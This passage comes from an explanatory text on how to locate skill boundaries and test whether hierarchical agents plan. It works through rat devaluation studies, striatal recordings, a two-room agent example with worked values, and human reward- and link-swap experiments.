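On trials where people persist with A1 and A2, the experimenter can use the third press to find out why. If people press A3 regardless of the state they have reached, a three-press sequence explains the persistence. If they instead choose a press that suits that state, there is no sign of a longer fixed sequence, and a cached value becomes the more likely explanation. Morris and Cushman (2019) later used different experiments to separate cached values from planned sequences, and found evidence of both in people.

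Another way to check for a hidden sequence is to start the agent in the middle of the task. According to Dezfouli and Balleine, an agent can launch a sequence only from the state where it learned to begin it. A person placed directly in front of the slot machine should therefore choose according to the machine. A stored link between the machine and a key would produce the same press however the person got there.

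### Boundaries that move

A boundary that an experimenter finds during training may have moved by the time of the test. Learners often break a long series of movements into short chunks and later join these into longer ones, as *Non-parametric Algorithm to Isolate Chunks in Response Sequences* explains. Dezfouli and Balleine offer a rule for when this should happen. Running the action a′ straight after a saves the time needed for a decision, but sometimes a′ will be the wrong thing to do. The agent should join the two if

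Σ p(s′|s,a) [ V(s′) − Q(s′,a′) ] < R̄ × τ

The left side is the average loss from always taking a′ instead of the best action in whatever state s′ follows. On the right, τ (tau) is the time saved and R̄ is the average reward per unit of time.

Suppose an agent's first action leads to two states equally often. In one state, a second action, a′, is best. In the other, a′ earns one drop of juice and the best action earns two. Always following the first action with a′ therefore loses half a drop on average. In the simulations, a planned decision takes 400 milliseconds and the next item in a sequence takes 100, so joining the actions saves 0.3 seconds. If the agent earns an average of two drops a second, the time saved is worth 0.6 drops, which exceeds the loss, and the sequence forms. At one drop a second, the time saved is worth only 0.3 drops, and the agent keeps choosing each action separately.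 Whether the same two actions form one skill or two can therefore depend on the average reward rate.

People's aims may also matter. Wu, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Chunking as a rational solution to the speed–accuracy trade-off*, present a model that predicts longer chunks, on average, for people trying to be fast than for people trying to be accurate.

Sequences can also break up. In the model of Dezfouli and Balleine, an agent doesn't recalculate the loss while running a sequence, so a change partway through has no immediate effect. The sequence breaks up only once the average reward has fallen far enough. Experimenters often withhold rewards during a test to prevent new learning, and a long test without rewards could break up the skill they want to examine. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine saw possible signs of this in heavily trained rats, whose lever pressing became more sensitive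 to the food's value as such a test went on.

### Start and stop signals in the brain

Brain recordings might show boundaries between skills that are not visible in behaviour. Most of this work concerns the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps to control learned actions. Jin and Costa trained rodents to press a lever a fixed number of times for food. Dezfouli and Balleine report that in this experiment some neurons in the striatum changed their activity at the first or last press of the series, and that this did not simply reflect the action's value or timing. *Dorsal striatum coding for the timely execution of action sequences* found a similar pattern in rats. About half of 867 recorded units were more active just before a learned sequence, at its end, or both. On average, those units were less active than usual during the sequence.

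A sequence can also have boundaries inside it. Geddes, Li and Jin (2018), in *Optogenetic editing reveals the hierarchical organization of learned action sequences*, trained mice to press a left lever twice and then a right lever twice. Over half of the task-related neurons in the striatum's direct pathway marked the start or stop of the whole series. In the indirect pathway, 31% were active at the change from left to right, compared with 6% in the direct pathway. The researchers then used light to stimulate each pathway during pressing. A half-second pulse to the direct pathway often added one more left press. Stimulating the indirect pathway could remove the rest of the current pair, yet the mice still performed the next pair with the right timing and length. A simple chain, in which each press triggers the next, would not explain this. The four presses may therefore count as one skill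 or two, depending on which level of the hierarchy is being tested.

Sales-Carbonell et al., in *No Discrete Start/Stop Signals in the Dorsal Striatum of Mice*, did not find such signals in mice that had learned to run and then stop. They could not divide the neurons into separate groups for starting, continuing and stopping. Activity followed running speed from trial to trial, and other movements such as licking also affected it. Since animals speed up at the start of most actions and slow down at the end, a neuron that tracks speed can look as if it marks a boundary. Neural markers are more convincing when they agree with the behavioural signs, or when stimulation moves the boundary.

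### Finding boundaries in artificial agents

With an artificial agent, the experimenter may be able to read the boundary between skills from a log, because many hierarchical agents store the current skill in an explicit variable. The log should record each time the selector makes a choice as well as the skill it chooses, because it may choose the same skill twice in a row. The log should also record interruptions, like those in the navigation task of Sutton and colleagues. Skill-JEPA sets a boundary after every fourth primitive action by design. The skill label in a log can still be misleading if the lower level has learned to ignore it.

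When there are no labels, a program can search the record of states and actions for change points, the moments at which one rule for acting stops fitting and another starts. Suppose a robot moves six squares east and then six squares north. A single rule that picks east or north with equal probability would produce that exact record with probability (½)¹², or 1 in 4,096. Two rules, "always east" followed by "always north", would produce it with probability 1, but they add a boundary. The program has to penalize each boundary, because otherwise it could fit any record perfectly by starting a new skill at every step.

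But a robot can change direction without changing skill. It may have followed one closed-loop skill for reaching a doorway round a corner, whose rule is to go east in the corridor and north after the bend. That single rule also gives the record a probability of 1. The program should therefore compare rules that link states to actions. The most useful evidence comes from times when the robot acts differently in the same state, since a single fixed rule cannot easily explain them.

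A third method trains a network to find the boundaries. The network models the agent's actions using a hidden code that stands for the current skill. At each step, a switching signal between 0 and 1 controls whether the code may change, and a high value marks a likely boundary. The controller of Kobayashi and colleagues learns such a signal. Training still has to discourage switching too often, and how strongly it does so affects how long the skills appear to be. The boundaries it finds are a hypothesis about the agent to check against the behavioural signs.

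### A boundary in the wrong place

In the two-room example, suppose room A has the apple on its left shelf and the bread on its right, and room B has the dates on its left shelf and the cheese on its right. After many visits, the agent has joined walking left and reaching left into one fixed skill, "fetch the apple", and walking right and reaching right into another, "fetch the cheese". In the hall, the selector predicts an apple worth 10 from the first skill and cheese worth 8 from the second, so it starts the first. One day the left corridor leads to room B. The agent walks in, reaches left and gets dates worth 2, although the cheese was within reach.

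The selector made its only choice in the hall, by planning. An experimenter who thinks that the walk is a complete skill has placed the boundary too early, and will believe that the selector also had a free choice in room B. Because it repeated an old response there instead of taking the better food, the experimenter will wrongly conclude that it is reactive. A fairer test would tell the agent that apples have lost value before it sets off. If its skill model records that "fetch the apple" ends with an apple, a selector that looks up an apple's current value will fetch the cheese.

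The opposite mistake is to place the boundary too late. Suppose a second agent does choose again at the doorway, using cached values. Sent unexpectedly to room B, it looks up 8 for the cheese and 2 for the dates, and takes the cheese. An experimenter who counts the walk and the reach as one skill will conclude that the skill adapted its actions to the new room, and may credit the skill internals with planning. But the adjustment came from a reactive selector, and neither level need have planned.

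Lookahead depth also depends on where the boundary is drawn. A selector that works through the walk and then the reach has a lookahead of two if they are separate skills, but only one if they are a single skill.

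## Changing what outcomes are worth

An experimenter who knows where a skill ends can test the selector by outcome revaluation, which here means changing the worth of one outcome beyond that point. Every action and corridor still leads where it did before, so the movements that make up each skill are as suitable as they were. A selector that plans should start a different skill, and each skill, once started, should run as it did in training.

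### Train, revalue, test

The agent first learns that different skills lead to different outcomes. A rat might learn to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar water.

The experimenter then changes the worth of one outcome while the agent has no opportunity to choose. If a rat could press the lever and then taste the devalued food, it could lower its cached value for pressing, and a reactive selector would pass the test. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, describe two common ways to lower an outcome's worth. A rat can eat its fill of one food shortly before the test, or it can eat the food and then receive an injection that makes it ill, and so comes to dislike the taste. With an artificial agent, the experimenter can often edit the reward directly.

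Finally, the agent chooses again, but its choices no longer produce the outcomes. Psychologists call this testing in extinction. It prevents the agent from learning during the test, so any difference in its choices must come from combining what it already knew. Balleine and Dezfouli note that when presses do deliver the devalued food, even heavily trained rats soon stop pressing.

Dezfouli and Balleine report a typical result from 32 rats that pressed a lever for sugar solution. Some earned 120 deliveries and others 360. At each level of training, half the rats then filled up on the solution and half on their usual chow. All the rats then had five minutes with the lever, without rewards. Among the rats with less training, those full of sugar solution pressed less than those full of chow, but there was no such difference among the rats with more training.

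The drop in the less trained rats is informative because nothing had happened at the lever to discourage them. The lack of a difference in the others is harder to interpret. Balleine and Dezfouli warn that calling such behaviour a habit means claiming that an effect is absent, and that a confused or forgetful animal would give the same result. Insensitivity to devaluation is also not a reliable sign of long training. Iguchi et al. (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days, and found that devaluation reduced pressing only in the 8-day group. The 2-day rats can hardly have formed a habit through overtraining, and they may not yet have learned what the lever produced.

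An experimenter should check that the revaluation worked and that the agent knows which skill leads to which outcome. With rats, the experimenter can check the revaluation by offering a free choice between the foods after the test. Using a second food as the control also helps, because a full rat may do less of everything.

### How much of the change belongs to each level

Suppose the experimenter records which skills the agent starts and what it does during each one, both with and without revaluation. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, written D, measures how far the two records differ. For two sets of probabilities over the same choices, it is

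D(new || old) = Σ new(x) × ln [ new(x) / old(x) ]

D is zero if the probabilities are identical, and it grows as the new behaviour becomes more surprising to someone who expected the old behaviour. Its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used.

The probability that an agent starts skill *o* and then takes action *a* is the probability that the selector picks *o*, multiplied by the probability of *a* within *o*. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, the divergence splits into a part for each level:

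D(new behaviour || old behaviour) = D(new selector || old selector) + Σ new selector(o) × D(new internals of o || old internals of o)

The sum on the right is an average over skills, weighted by how often the agent now starts each one.

Take an agent that used to go left on 90% of trips and right on 10%. After revaluation, it goes left on 20% and right on 80%, and it walks down each corridor exactly as before. The selector's part is

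0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = −0.30 + 1.66 = 1.36 nats

The internals contribute zero, so all 1.36 nats come from the selector. Now suppose the agent also pauses halfway down the right corridor on 20% of walks, up from 5%. The divergence within that skill is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.95) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05), or 0.14 nats. The agent starts the skill on 80% of trips, so this adds 0.11 nats, for a total of 1.47. The same change in the left corridor would add only 0.03, because the agent now seldom goes there. To find out whether a neglected skill has changed, an experimenter should make the agent start it more often.

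The same calculation works for skills that last many steps. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that the divergence over a whole run is the sum of the divergences at each step. The effects of actions cancel out because they are the same in both records, as is the case when only the worth of outcomes has changed.

The split is exact only if the experimenter knows which skill was running. *Reinforcement Learning with Options and State Representation* (2024) proves that for primitive actions alone, the sum of the two parts is an upper limit on the divergence. The true divergence can be much lower. If both walks begin with the same step towards the hall door, the divergence for that step is zero, even though revaluation has changed the selector by 1.36 nats. The difference appears once the paths separate. *Priors, Hierarchy, and Information Asymmetry for Skill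 Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same limit to compare artificial agents, and notes that the part for the internals is zero when two agents share the same lower level.

The "old" record should come from agents that took the same test without revaluation, because the absence of rewards changes behaviour by itself. D becomes infinite if the agent now does something it never did before, so the experimenter has to give every choice at least a small probability. Estimates of D from a few trials also tend to be above zero even when nothing has changed, which is another reason to have a control group.

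### A bad apple and better dates

The effect of revaluation depends on the kind of selector, as the two-room example shows. Room A, on the left, has the apple (worth 10) and the bread (4), and room B, on the right, has the cheese (8) and the dates (2). Every trained agent goes left and takes the apple.

Suppose an agent eats an apple somewhere else, falls ill and learns that apples are now worth 0. The experimenter then puts the agent back in the hall for one trip, in which it has to choose one skill in the hall and another in the room. The planners' skill models record which food each food-taking skill ends with, and the planners look up what that food is now worth.

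The reactive selector still has its old values of 10 for going left and 8 for going right, so it goes left. In room A its stored value for the apple is also still 10, so it takes the apple and earns 0.

The selector with one skill of lookahead also goes left, because its leaf values for the two rooms are still 10 and 8. Once it is in room A, the food is one skill away, so it computes 0 for the apple and 4 for the bread, takes the bread and earns 4.

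The successor-feature selector predicts an apple on the left, now worth 0, and cheese on the right, worth 8. It goes right and earns 8.

The selector with two skills of lookahead calculates that the best food in room A is now the bread, worth 4. It too goes right for the cheese and earns 8.

The apple test therefore does not separate successor features from two-skill lookahead. To separate them, the experimenter can start again with freshly trained agents, leave the apple at 10 and raise the dates from 2 to 12. The reactive selector still has 8 stored for going right, and the one-skill planner still uses 8 as its leaf value for room B, so both go left and earn 10 from the apple. The successor-feature selector also goes left and earns 10, because its stored features for going right contain no dates. Only the two-skill planner finds that it can go right and take the dates, which earns it 12.

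| Selector | Apple falls to 0 | Dates rise to 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive, with cached values | left, apple: 0 | left, apple: 10 |
| One skill of lookahead, old leaf values | left, bread: 4 | left, apple: 10 |
| Successor features | right, cheese: 8 | left, apple: 10 |
| Two skills of lookahead | right, cheese: 8 | right, dates: 12 |

The reactive selector and the one-skill planner make the same choice in the hall in both tests, so an experimenter who recorded only that choice would wrongly conclude that the planner acts from habit. In the apple test, the two differ when choosing between apple and bread, because one skill is enough to reach the changed outcome. They also differ in the dates test if the experimenter starts the agent in room B. There the one-skill planner takes the dates, while the reactive selector takes the cheese because its stored values are still 8 for the cheese and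 2 for the dates.

Like the apple test, most animal experiments lower the worth of something the animal has been working for. A selector that uses successor features can pass such a test without searching ahead. Raising the worth of something the agent has been ignoring is a harder test, because the agent has to discover that its own later choice should change.

To find out what an agent computes when it chooses, the experimenter should also leave as little time as possible between the bad apple and the test. If the agent has an idle hour in between, it might replay the task from memory and lower the value of room A to 4. The one-skill planner would then go right, and so would a reactive selector that updated its stored values in the same way.

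### Revaluing the end of a sequence

Ostlund, Winterbauer and Balleine (2009) applied revaluation to whole sequences of actions. As Dezfouli and Balleine describe the experiment, rats learned that pressing lever 1 and then lever 2 earned one outcome, while pressing lever 2 and then lever 1 earned another. The experimenters devalued one of the outcomes and tested the rats without rewards. The rats less often performed the sequence that had led to the devalued outcome.

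Both sequences contain the same two presses. Suppose a rat used to perform each sequence 50 times, and after devaluation performs one 20 times and the other 80 times. It still presses each lever 100 times. Someone who counted only presses would see no effect and might call the rat habitual, although its selector's choices had changed a great deal. Balleine and Dezfouli report that in the actual experiment, individual presses appeared insensitive to devaluation but the sequences did not. They use this result to argue against accounts in which habitual sequences carry no values.

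The result is good evidence that the rats chose between sequences by the food each would bring. A selector with only a cached value for each sequence would not have changed its choices in a test without rewards. But the rats did not need to look more than one skill ahead, since the food came at the end of the sequence. They may not have used a skill model either, because a stored link from each sequence to its usual food, combined with the food's current worth, would produce the same choices.

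A similar idea can show whether two actions form a unit when there is only one sequence to study. *The NK1 antagonist L-733,060 facilitates sequence learning* explains the reasoning for rats that press two levers in order. If the presses form one unit, devaluation should reduce both equally, because the rat starts fewer whole sequences. If they are separate, presses on the lever nearer to the food should fall more. An equal drop therefore suggests that devaluation changed the selector but not the steps within the sequence.

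Garr and Delamater (2019), in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, tested more directly whether a sequence runs as before once a rat has started it. Their rats faced two levers and earned a pellet only by pressing left and then right. Of the 55 rats that learned the task, 28 trained for 20 days and 27 for 60 days. Before each test, a rat spent an hour eating either the pellets it had been earning or a different kind. It then had five minutes with the levers, during which pressing earned no pellets. When the rats could choose freely between the two foods afterwards, both groups showed a preference of at least 80% for the kind they had not just eaten, which confirmed that the treatment had worked.

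Both groups performed fewer left–right sequences when they were full of the pellets those sequences earned. This held even though the rats with 60 days of training were more accurate and more repetitive, so practice alone had not made the selector insensitive to the pellets' value.

The timing was less consistent with a planning selector that starts fixed skills. If devaluation affects only the choice of sequence, a rat may hesitate before the first press but should move on to the second as quickly as before. The rats with 20 days of training behaved this way. The rats with 60 days started about as quickly as before but took longer to get from the left lever to the right. If a pause counts as an action, the divergence within the skill is above zero in the 60-day rats.

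Garr and Delamater concluded that the food's worth had come to influence the end of the sequence more than its start, which partly contradicts the hierarchical account of Dezfouli and Balleine. The rats may also have made a fresh decision between the presses, in which case the pair was not a single skill. The experiment cannot show whether they did, because every rewarded sequence had the same two presses in the same order.

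How an animal trains may matter more than how long it trains. In *Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum*, rats learned to poke their noses into a series of holes in order. Extended training did not make them less sensitive to devaluation. Rats did become insensitive if they earned food only for perfect sequences, with a time-out after any mistake, but not if they trained under more flexible rules. The food came after a completed sequence, so a selector that planned should have taken the food's worth into account. The rats under the strict rule may have been choosing the sequence from a cache, or their sequence may have grown to run past the food into the next round.

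### Outcomes inside a skill

An outcome that the agent meets partway through a skill creates a problem for the whole method. Suppose the agent eats a nut in the left corridor on its way to room A. The nut is worth 3, so the skill model for going left has a reward part of 3. All other outcomes have their original values again. A selector that looks two skills ahead computes 3 for the walk plus 10 for the apple, or 13, against 8 for going right.

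The agent now learns, somewhere else, that these nuts are worth −6. Going left would bring −6 + 10 = 4, so the agent would do better to go right. But a standard skill model, as *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it, stores only the total reward for the walk, which is still 3. The selector computes 3 + 10 = 13 again and goes left.

Searching deeper would not help, since every longer plan that begins with "go left" starts from the same 3. The selector is still planning, though, and would respond to a change at the end of the route. If apples fell to 0 and nuts kept their worth, bread would be the best food in room A. The selector would then compute 3 + 4 = 7 for going left, and it would go right for 8. Whether this agent appears to plan or to act from habit therefore depends on which food the experimenter spoils.

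An agent would not have this blind spot if it simulated each primitive step or, as Yao and colleagues proposed, stored the places a skill visits. It would count −6 for one visit to the nut, add 10 for the apple, and go right.

Dezfouli and colleagues used this blind spot to explain why heavily trained animals seem not to care what their food is worth. Experiments can distinguish their account from the usual one. If habits come from cached values, as is usually assumed, an animal should be insensitive to devaluation wherever the outcome falls. If they come from planning over fixed sequences, as Dezfouli and colleagues propose, it should be insensitive only to outcomes inside a sequence. In the two-stage game with slot machines, for example, the machines come between the two key presses, so a person who chooses both presses as a unit will ignore a change in a machine's value.

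In the usual experiment with one lever, the rat repeats a cycle in which it presses the lever, enters the food tray, eats, and returns to press again. With enough practice, entering the tray and pressing the lever could become one unit, with the food in the middle rather than at the end. The rat would then press after visiting the tray because pressing is the next step in the unit, regardless of how much it now values the food.

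Dezfouli and Balleine had already simulated this. After 3,000 choices, their model still evaluated each action separately, and it pressed the lever less as soon as the reward was devalued. After 9,000 choices, it had joined tray entry and pressing into one sequence, and it kept pressing after devaluation. It adapted only once the lack of rewards had broken up the sequence. This led to the unusual prediction that a long enough test without rewards should make a habitual animal sensitive to devaluation again. They noted that nobody had tested this, largely because animals press so little late in such a test that any change would be hard to see.

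Dezfouli and colleagues ran the test on 20 male rats. For three days, every lever press produced sugar solution. Over the next 12 sessions, a press produced the solution only after an unpredictable wait, which averaged 15 seconds at first, then 30 and finally 60. Each rat received about 450 deliveries in all. On each of the following three days, the rats could drink the solution freely for half an hour. Half then received injections of lithium chloride, which causes illness, and the other half received harmless saline. The next day, all the rats could press the lever for ten minutes, without rewards.

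In the first five minutes, the two groups pressed at almost the same rate (p = 0.91), as expected of overtrained rats. In the last five, the rats that had learned to dislike the solution pressed significantly less than the others (p = 0.016). The change between the two halves was also significant (p = 0.026). Without that result, finding an effect in only one half could have been chance.

Cached values alone do not explain this. Neither group received anything for pressing, so the stored value of a press should have fallen at the same rate in both. For the groups to press at different rates, the rats had to use knowledge about the solution that they had gained away from the lever. They had this knowledge from the start, but it affected their pressing only after several minutes.

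The experiment gives weaker support to the claim that sequences had broken up. Dezfouli and colleagues inferred this from the rate of pressing and did not directly show that presses and tray entries were no longer linked. They acknowledged two other explanations. The rat may treat a lever that no longer delivers rewards as a new situation, where old habits have less influence. It may also infer from the missing rewards that its environment has become changeable, and according to several theories, animals rely more on planning when their stored values are uncertain. In either case, planning could take over during the test even if no sequence had ever formed. With only ten rats in each group, the size of the effect is also uncertain.

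Experiments with two levers are similarly ambiguous. Animals that can press either of two levers for food tend to remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. Dezfouli and colleagues argue that this is because the lever an animal presses after visiting the tray varies, so no fixed sequence that includes the food forms. Supporters of the cached-value account reply that an animal must keep planning to choose between two similar levers whose worth may change. An experimenter could test these explanations by keeping the environment stable and varying only the order of the actions. The sequence account predicts that the animals will stay sensitive to devaluation, while the cached-value account predicts that habits will form because the environment is stable.

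More detailed recordings of behaviour can help by showing which presses belong to a sequence. Balleine and Dezfouli describe a 2019 study by Halbout and colleagues, who separated lever presses that rats followed with an approach to the food tray from presses on their own. Devaluation reduced both kinds, but reduced the press-and-approach pairs less, so these made up a larger share of the remaining presses. Balleine and Dezfouli take this as support for their view that habits are sequences, but the fit is imperfect. A sequence that ends at the food tray ends with the food, so a planning selector should respond to the food's change in value. To explain the result, the sequence would have to continue past the food, perhaps as far as the next press.

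## Changing what actions and skills lead to

Outcome revaluation changes the value of a food and leaves every route as it was. An experimenter can instead keep each food's value fixed and change where actions or skills lead. Breaking the path that a skill follows tests the skill's internals first and the selector only indirectly. The change tests the selector if the path still works but leads somewhere new.

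The two-room agent can face both kinds of change. Room A, on the left, again holds the apple (10) and the bread (4), and room B, on the right, holds the cheese (8) and the dates (2). Each walk takes three steps and carries no penalty.

### A blocked corridor

Suppose a crate now blocks the left corridor and can't be seen from the hall. A side passage still leads to room A, but it takes five steps instead of three. The agent might do one of three things on its next trip.

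| What the agent does | Earns | What this says about each level |
|---|---|---|
| Starts "go left" and takes the side passage | 10 | The skill adapted; the selector had nothing to correct |
| Starts "go left" and stalls at the crate | 0 | The skill is rigid; the selector did not know about the crate or did not use the knowledge |
| Starts "go right" | 8 | The selector used the news of the crate |

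The detour is evidence about how the skill works internally, but it isn't always evidence of planning. A skill that searches with a one-step model will find the side passage once it detects the crate. A cached closed-loop skill may also take the passage if it encountered crates during training and has stored responses for going around them. The experimenter should therefore choose a passage that the agent knows from other errands but has never used to reach room A.

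A stall shows that the skill is rigid, but it is weaker evidence about the selector. If the agent didn't know about the crate, a planning selector would have made the same choice. Even if the agent had seen the crate, the selector might compute a value of 10 for "go left", because its skill model doesn't represent individual squares.

Going right at once is the best evidence of planning at the upper level. It also shows that the selector predicts the agent's "go left" skill will fail. If the skill would have found the side passage, the selector planned with a wrong model and loses 2 as a result. The crate has to be out of sight because a reactive selector, especially one trained on many changed worlds, might have a stored response to seeing a crate in the hall.

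### How one level hides the other

When the skill itself finds a way around the crate, "go left" is still worth 10, so a planning selector and a reactive one both choose it and earn 10. An experimenter can see that the agent has adapted, but can't tell whether its selector plans.

One way to test whether the selector plans is to increase the penalty for each step. Suppose new agents train with a penalty of 1.5 per step. Going left is then worth 10 − 4.5 = 5.5, and going right is worth 8 − 4.5 = 3.5. After the crate arrives, the five-step detour reduces the value of going left to 10 − 7.5 = 2.5. A selector that plans with a corrected skill model now goes right, and the agent earns 3.5. A reactive selector still goes left, its skill finds the side passage, and the agent earns 2.5. The penalty per step has to be above 1 because the two extra steps must subtract more than the 2 points by which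 the apple exceeds the cheese. The agent also needs to know that the walk has become longer. Otherwise, a planner will use the old figure of −4.5 for the walk and make the same choice as the reactive selector.

A good selector can also hide a bad skill. If the agent goes right whenever it is told about a crate, it never runs the left-corridor skill in that situation, so the experiment can't show whether the skill would work. To test the skill, the experimenter can close the right corridor or start the agent a step into the left one.

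Comparing behaviour before and after a transition change also needs more care than after a revaluation. When only the worth of outcomes changes, the effects of actions cancel out of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between whole runs. Now they add a term of their own, the average over new runs of

Σ ln [ new p(s′|s,a) / old p(s′|s,a) ]

If an action leads somewhere it never led before, the old probability of that outcome is zero, so the term is infinite no matter how little the agent's choices have changed. The experimenter should leave this term out and compare what the agent chooses in each state.

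### Giving up halfway

An agent that stalls at the crate might still abandon the walk. Suppose the crate stands on the second square of the corridor. The agent takes one step in, sees the crate, steps back and walks to room B, taking five steps in all. If there is no penalty for steps, it earns 8, the same as an agent that headed for room B from the start. The experimenter therefore can't tell from the total reward whether the selector anticipated the problem or interrupted a failing skill, and should also record where the agent turned.

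A skill's stopping rule also affects when the selector can choose again. If "go left" stops only in room A, a rigid skill will push at the crate forever, and a selector that waits for it to finish will never make another choice. If the skill stops after six steps, the selector can choose again without interrupting it.

Interruption does not require planning. In the world where each step carries a penalty of 1.5, consider a reactive selector that looks up its stored values at every step. On the first square of the corridor, its stored values are 7 for continuing left (10 for the apple minus 3 for two steps) and 2 for going right (8 for the cheese minus 6 for four steps). Each push at the crate incurs the penalty and leaves the agent where it was, which lowers the value of going left by 0.75 if the learning rate is ½. After seven pushes that value is 1.75, and the agent turns round. A planner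 that recognised the crate could have turned round after the first look. With no step penalty and no discounting, the reactive selector would never turn round, because after every push it would still be on a square with a stored value of 10.

An agent that always runs each skill to its end loses some performance even when nothing is broken. Klissarov and colleagues note that primitive actions can always produce the best behaviour, but a fixed set of skills may not be able to. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) separates the loss caused by running each skill to its end when the agent acts from the loss caused by training the selector on the assumption that skills always run to their end.

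In their small example, an agent crosses a grid to a goal and loses 1 point per step. At one square, chance moves it an extra time on half of its visits, and the skill it is running may then no longer be the best one. The average returns were:

| Selector | Runs each skill to its end | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for running skills to the end | −12 | −11 |
| Optimised for choosing at every step | −14 | −8 |

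Letting the first selector interrupt skills saves one step on average, and optimising it for interruption saves three more. But a selector optimised for interruption does worst (−14) when it has to commit to each choice, so an experimenter who turns interruption off may see poor choices that are unrelated to whether the selector plans.

Liu and Jing proved that letting the selector choose a skill at every step never lowers a two-level agent's return, provided that the skills stay fixed and the selector was optimal for the way it originally ran them. The guarantee can fail in deeper hierarchies, where intermediate levels may optimize their own rewards.

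How much an agent gains from switching skills partway through depends on how often something unexpected happens. In a four-room grid where a third of moves went to a random neighbouring square, agents with eight skills needed 28.9 steps on average when they finished every skill and 23.4 when they could switch. Training the selector for switching reduced the average to 16.8. When a third of moves sent the agent to a random square anywhere in the grid, the three averages were 131.3, 104.8 and 69.1. In one of four simulated robot tasks, switching raised the success rate from 49.1% to 72.1%, but in the other three it added only two or three percentage points. Agents that switched freely from the beginning of training did poorly, because sticking with a skill helps an agent explore early in training.

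The selectors in the four-room grid chose using learned values, so they benefited from interruption without planning. An agent that sees a skill failing can drop it using only cached values.

### The rooms change places

To test the selector directly, the experimenter leaves both corridors clear and swaps where they come out. "Go left" now ends in room B and "go right" in room A. The walks feel the same, and the contents of each room are unchanged.

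Planners whose skill models include the swap now go right. The other two selectors use what they stored before it.

| Selector | Value of left | Value of right | What happens | Earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive, with cached values | 10 | 8 | left, then cheese | 8 |
| Successor features | 10 | 8 | left, then cheese | 8 |
| One skill of lookahead | 8 | 10 | right, then apple | 10 |
| Two skills of lookahead | 8 | 10 | right, then apple | 10 |

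This reverses the bad-apple test result for two of the selectors. The successor-feature selector now fails, and the one-skill planner passes because the values of the rooms are still correct and only the way to them has changed.

The destinations of both corridors have to change. If both led to room B, a planner would compute 8 for each and have no basis for choosing between them.

Each skill must also specify a route rather than just a destination. Suppose the left-hand skill is "get to room A by whatever way works" and plans its own steps. After the swap, a reactive selector starts that skill as usual, the skill takes the right corridor, and the agent earns 10. The lower level's planning again hides the selector's failure to plan. A skill that only follows the left corridor to its end avoids this problem.

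### Showing the change fairly

The agent has to learn about the swap, but leading it down each corridor from the hall spoils the test, because a reactive agent can then pass. Suppose the experimenter leads a reactive agent with a learning rate of ½ down each corridor twice. The stored value of going left falls from 10 to 9 and then to 8.5, because the agent keeps arriving at a room worth 8. The value of going right rises from 8 to 9 and then to 9.5. On its next free trip the agent goes right and takes the apple, as a planner would, although it has only averaged its own experience.

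The experimenter should therefore let the agent update its model without giving it a chance to update the value of starting each skill in the hall. With people, the simplest way is to tell them that the corridors have changed places. An artificial agent that accepts written descriptions can be told the same thing. Animals have to learn of the change in another way, such as by being started partway along the route.

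Starting an animal partway along a route can make it fail the test even if it can plan. An animal that begins in the middle of the left corridor learns where the second half leads, but its skill model may cover only the complete walk from the hall. If it then goes left from the hall, it may have failed to connect what it learned to that model, rather than failed to plan. Dividing the route into two skills with a landing between them, and changing only the second, helps. The animal can then practise the changed part as a complete skill, and the experimenter can check that it has learned the change before returning it to the hall.

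### Changed rewards and changed links in people

*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes how researchers have used this arrangement with people. Participants first learn two sequences of three pictures, with a reward at the end of each sequence. In the next phase, every sequence starts from its second picture. Depending on the condition, the researchers swap either the two rewards or the two third pictures, which keep their rewards. Participants then say which of the two first pictures they prefer. They have not seen those pictures since the change, so ordinary learning cannot have corrected the pictures' cached values.

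Fifty-eight people each played twenty such games, of which eight swapped the rewards, eight swapped the links and four changed nothing. A person relying on cached values should ignore both kinds of swap, while a person who plans should respond equally to both. Someone who stores which outcomes tend to follow each picture, as a successor-feature selector does, should respond only to the reward swaps.

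People's preferences shifted more after rewards were swapped than after links were swapped (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01), and far more after links were swapped than when nothing had changed (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001). A mixture of planning and stored outcomes explains both results, but neither does alone. The mixture would also explain why people answered more slowly after the links had changed, if they were falling back on planning.

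A less interesting explanation is that people plan but learn links more slowly than rewards. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, which gave a similar task to 130 low-risk drinkers, simulated a planner of this kind. With each exposure to a change, the planner's estimates moved 90% of the way to a new reward but only 30% of the way to a new link. After three exposures, they would have moved 99.9% of the way for a reward and about 66% for a link.

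A second experiment with the original design tested this possibility. People moved through the rooms of a castle and made real choices. Of the 115 who took part, 88 learned the task well enough to be included. The experimenters added a condition in which a large new reward appeared behind a choice that people had learned to pass up. This follows the same logic as raising the worth of the dates in room B, a test that the successor-feature selector fails.

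The odds that people switched their first choice were about 0.45 times as high after a change in links as after a simple change in rewards. They were about 0.52 times as high after the large new reward appeared, and these two harder conditions did not differ significantly (p = 0.58). Slow learning of links can't explain the difficulty with the large new reward, because only rewards changed in that condition. The result is good evidence that people partly rely on stored predictions of what follows a choice.

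Shallow lookahead does not explain the pattern either. During the second phase, people relearned directly how good each middle room was, so a planner that looked one stage ahead and used those values would have done equally well in all three conditions. The experiments do not test what happens within a skill, because each move between rooms was a single choice with no lower-level actions.

### An obstacle that is no longer there

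Mice similarly depend on old routes when they flee. In *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process* (Shamash, Lee and colleagues, 2023), eight mice spent 20 minutes exploring a circular platform with a shelter on one side and an obstacle in the way. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. Between 2 and 30 minutes later, a threatening sound sent each mouse running for the shelter.

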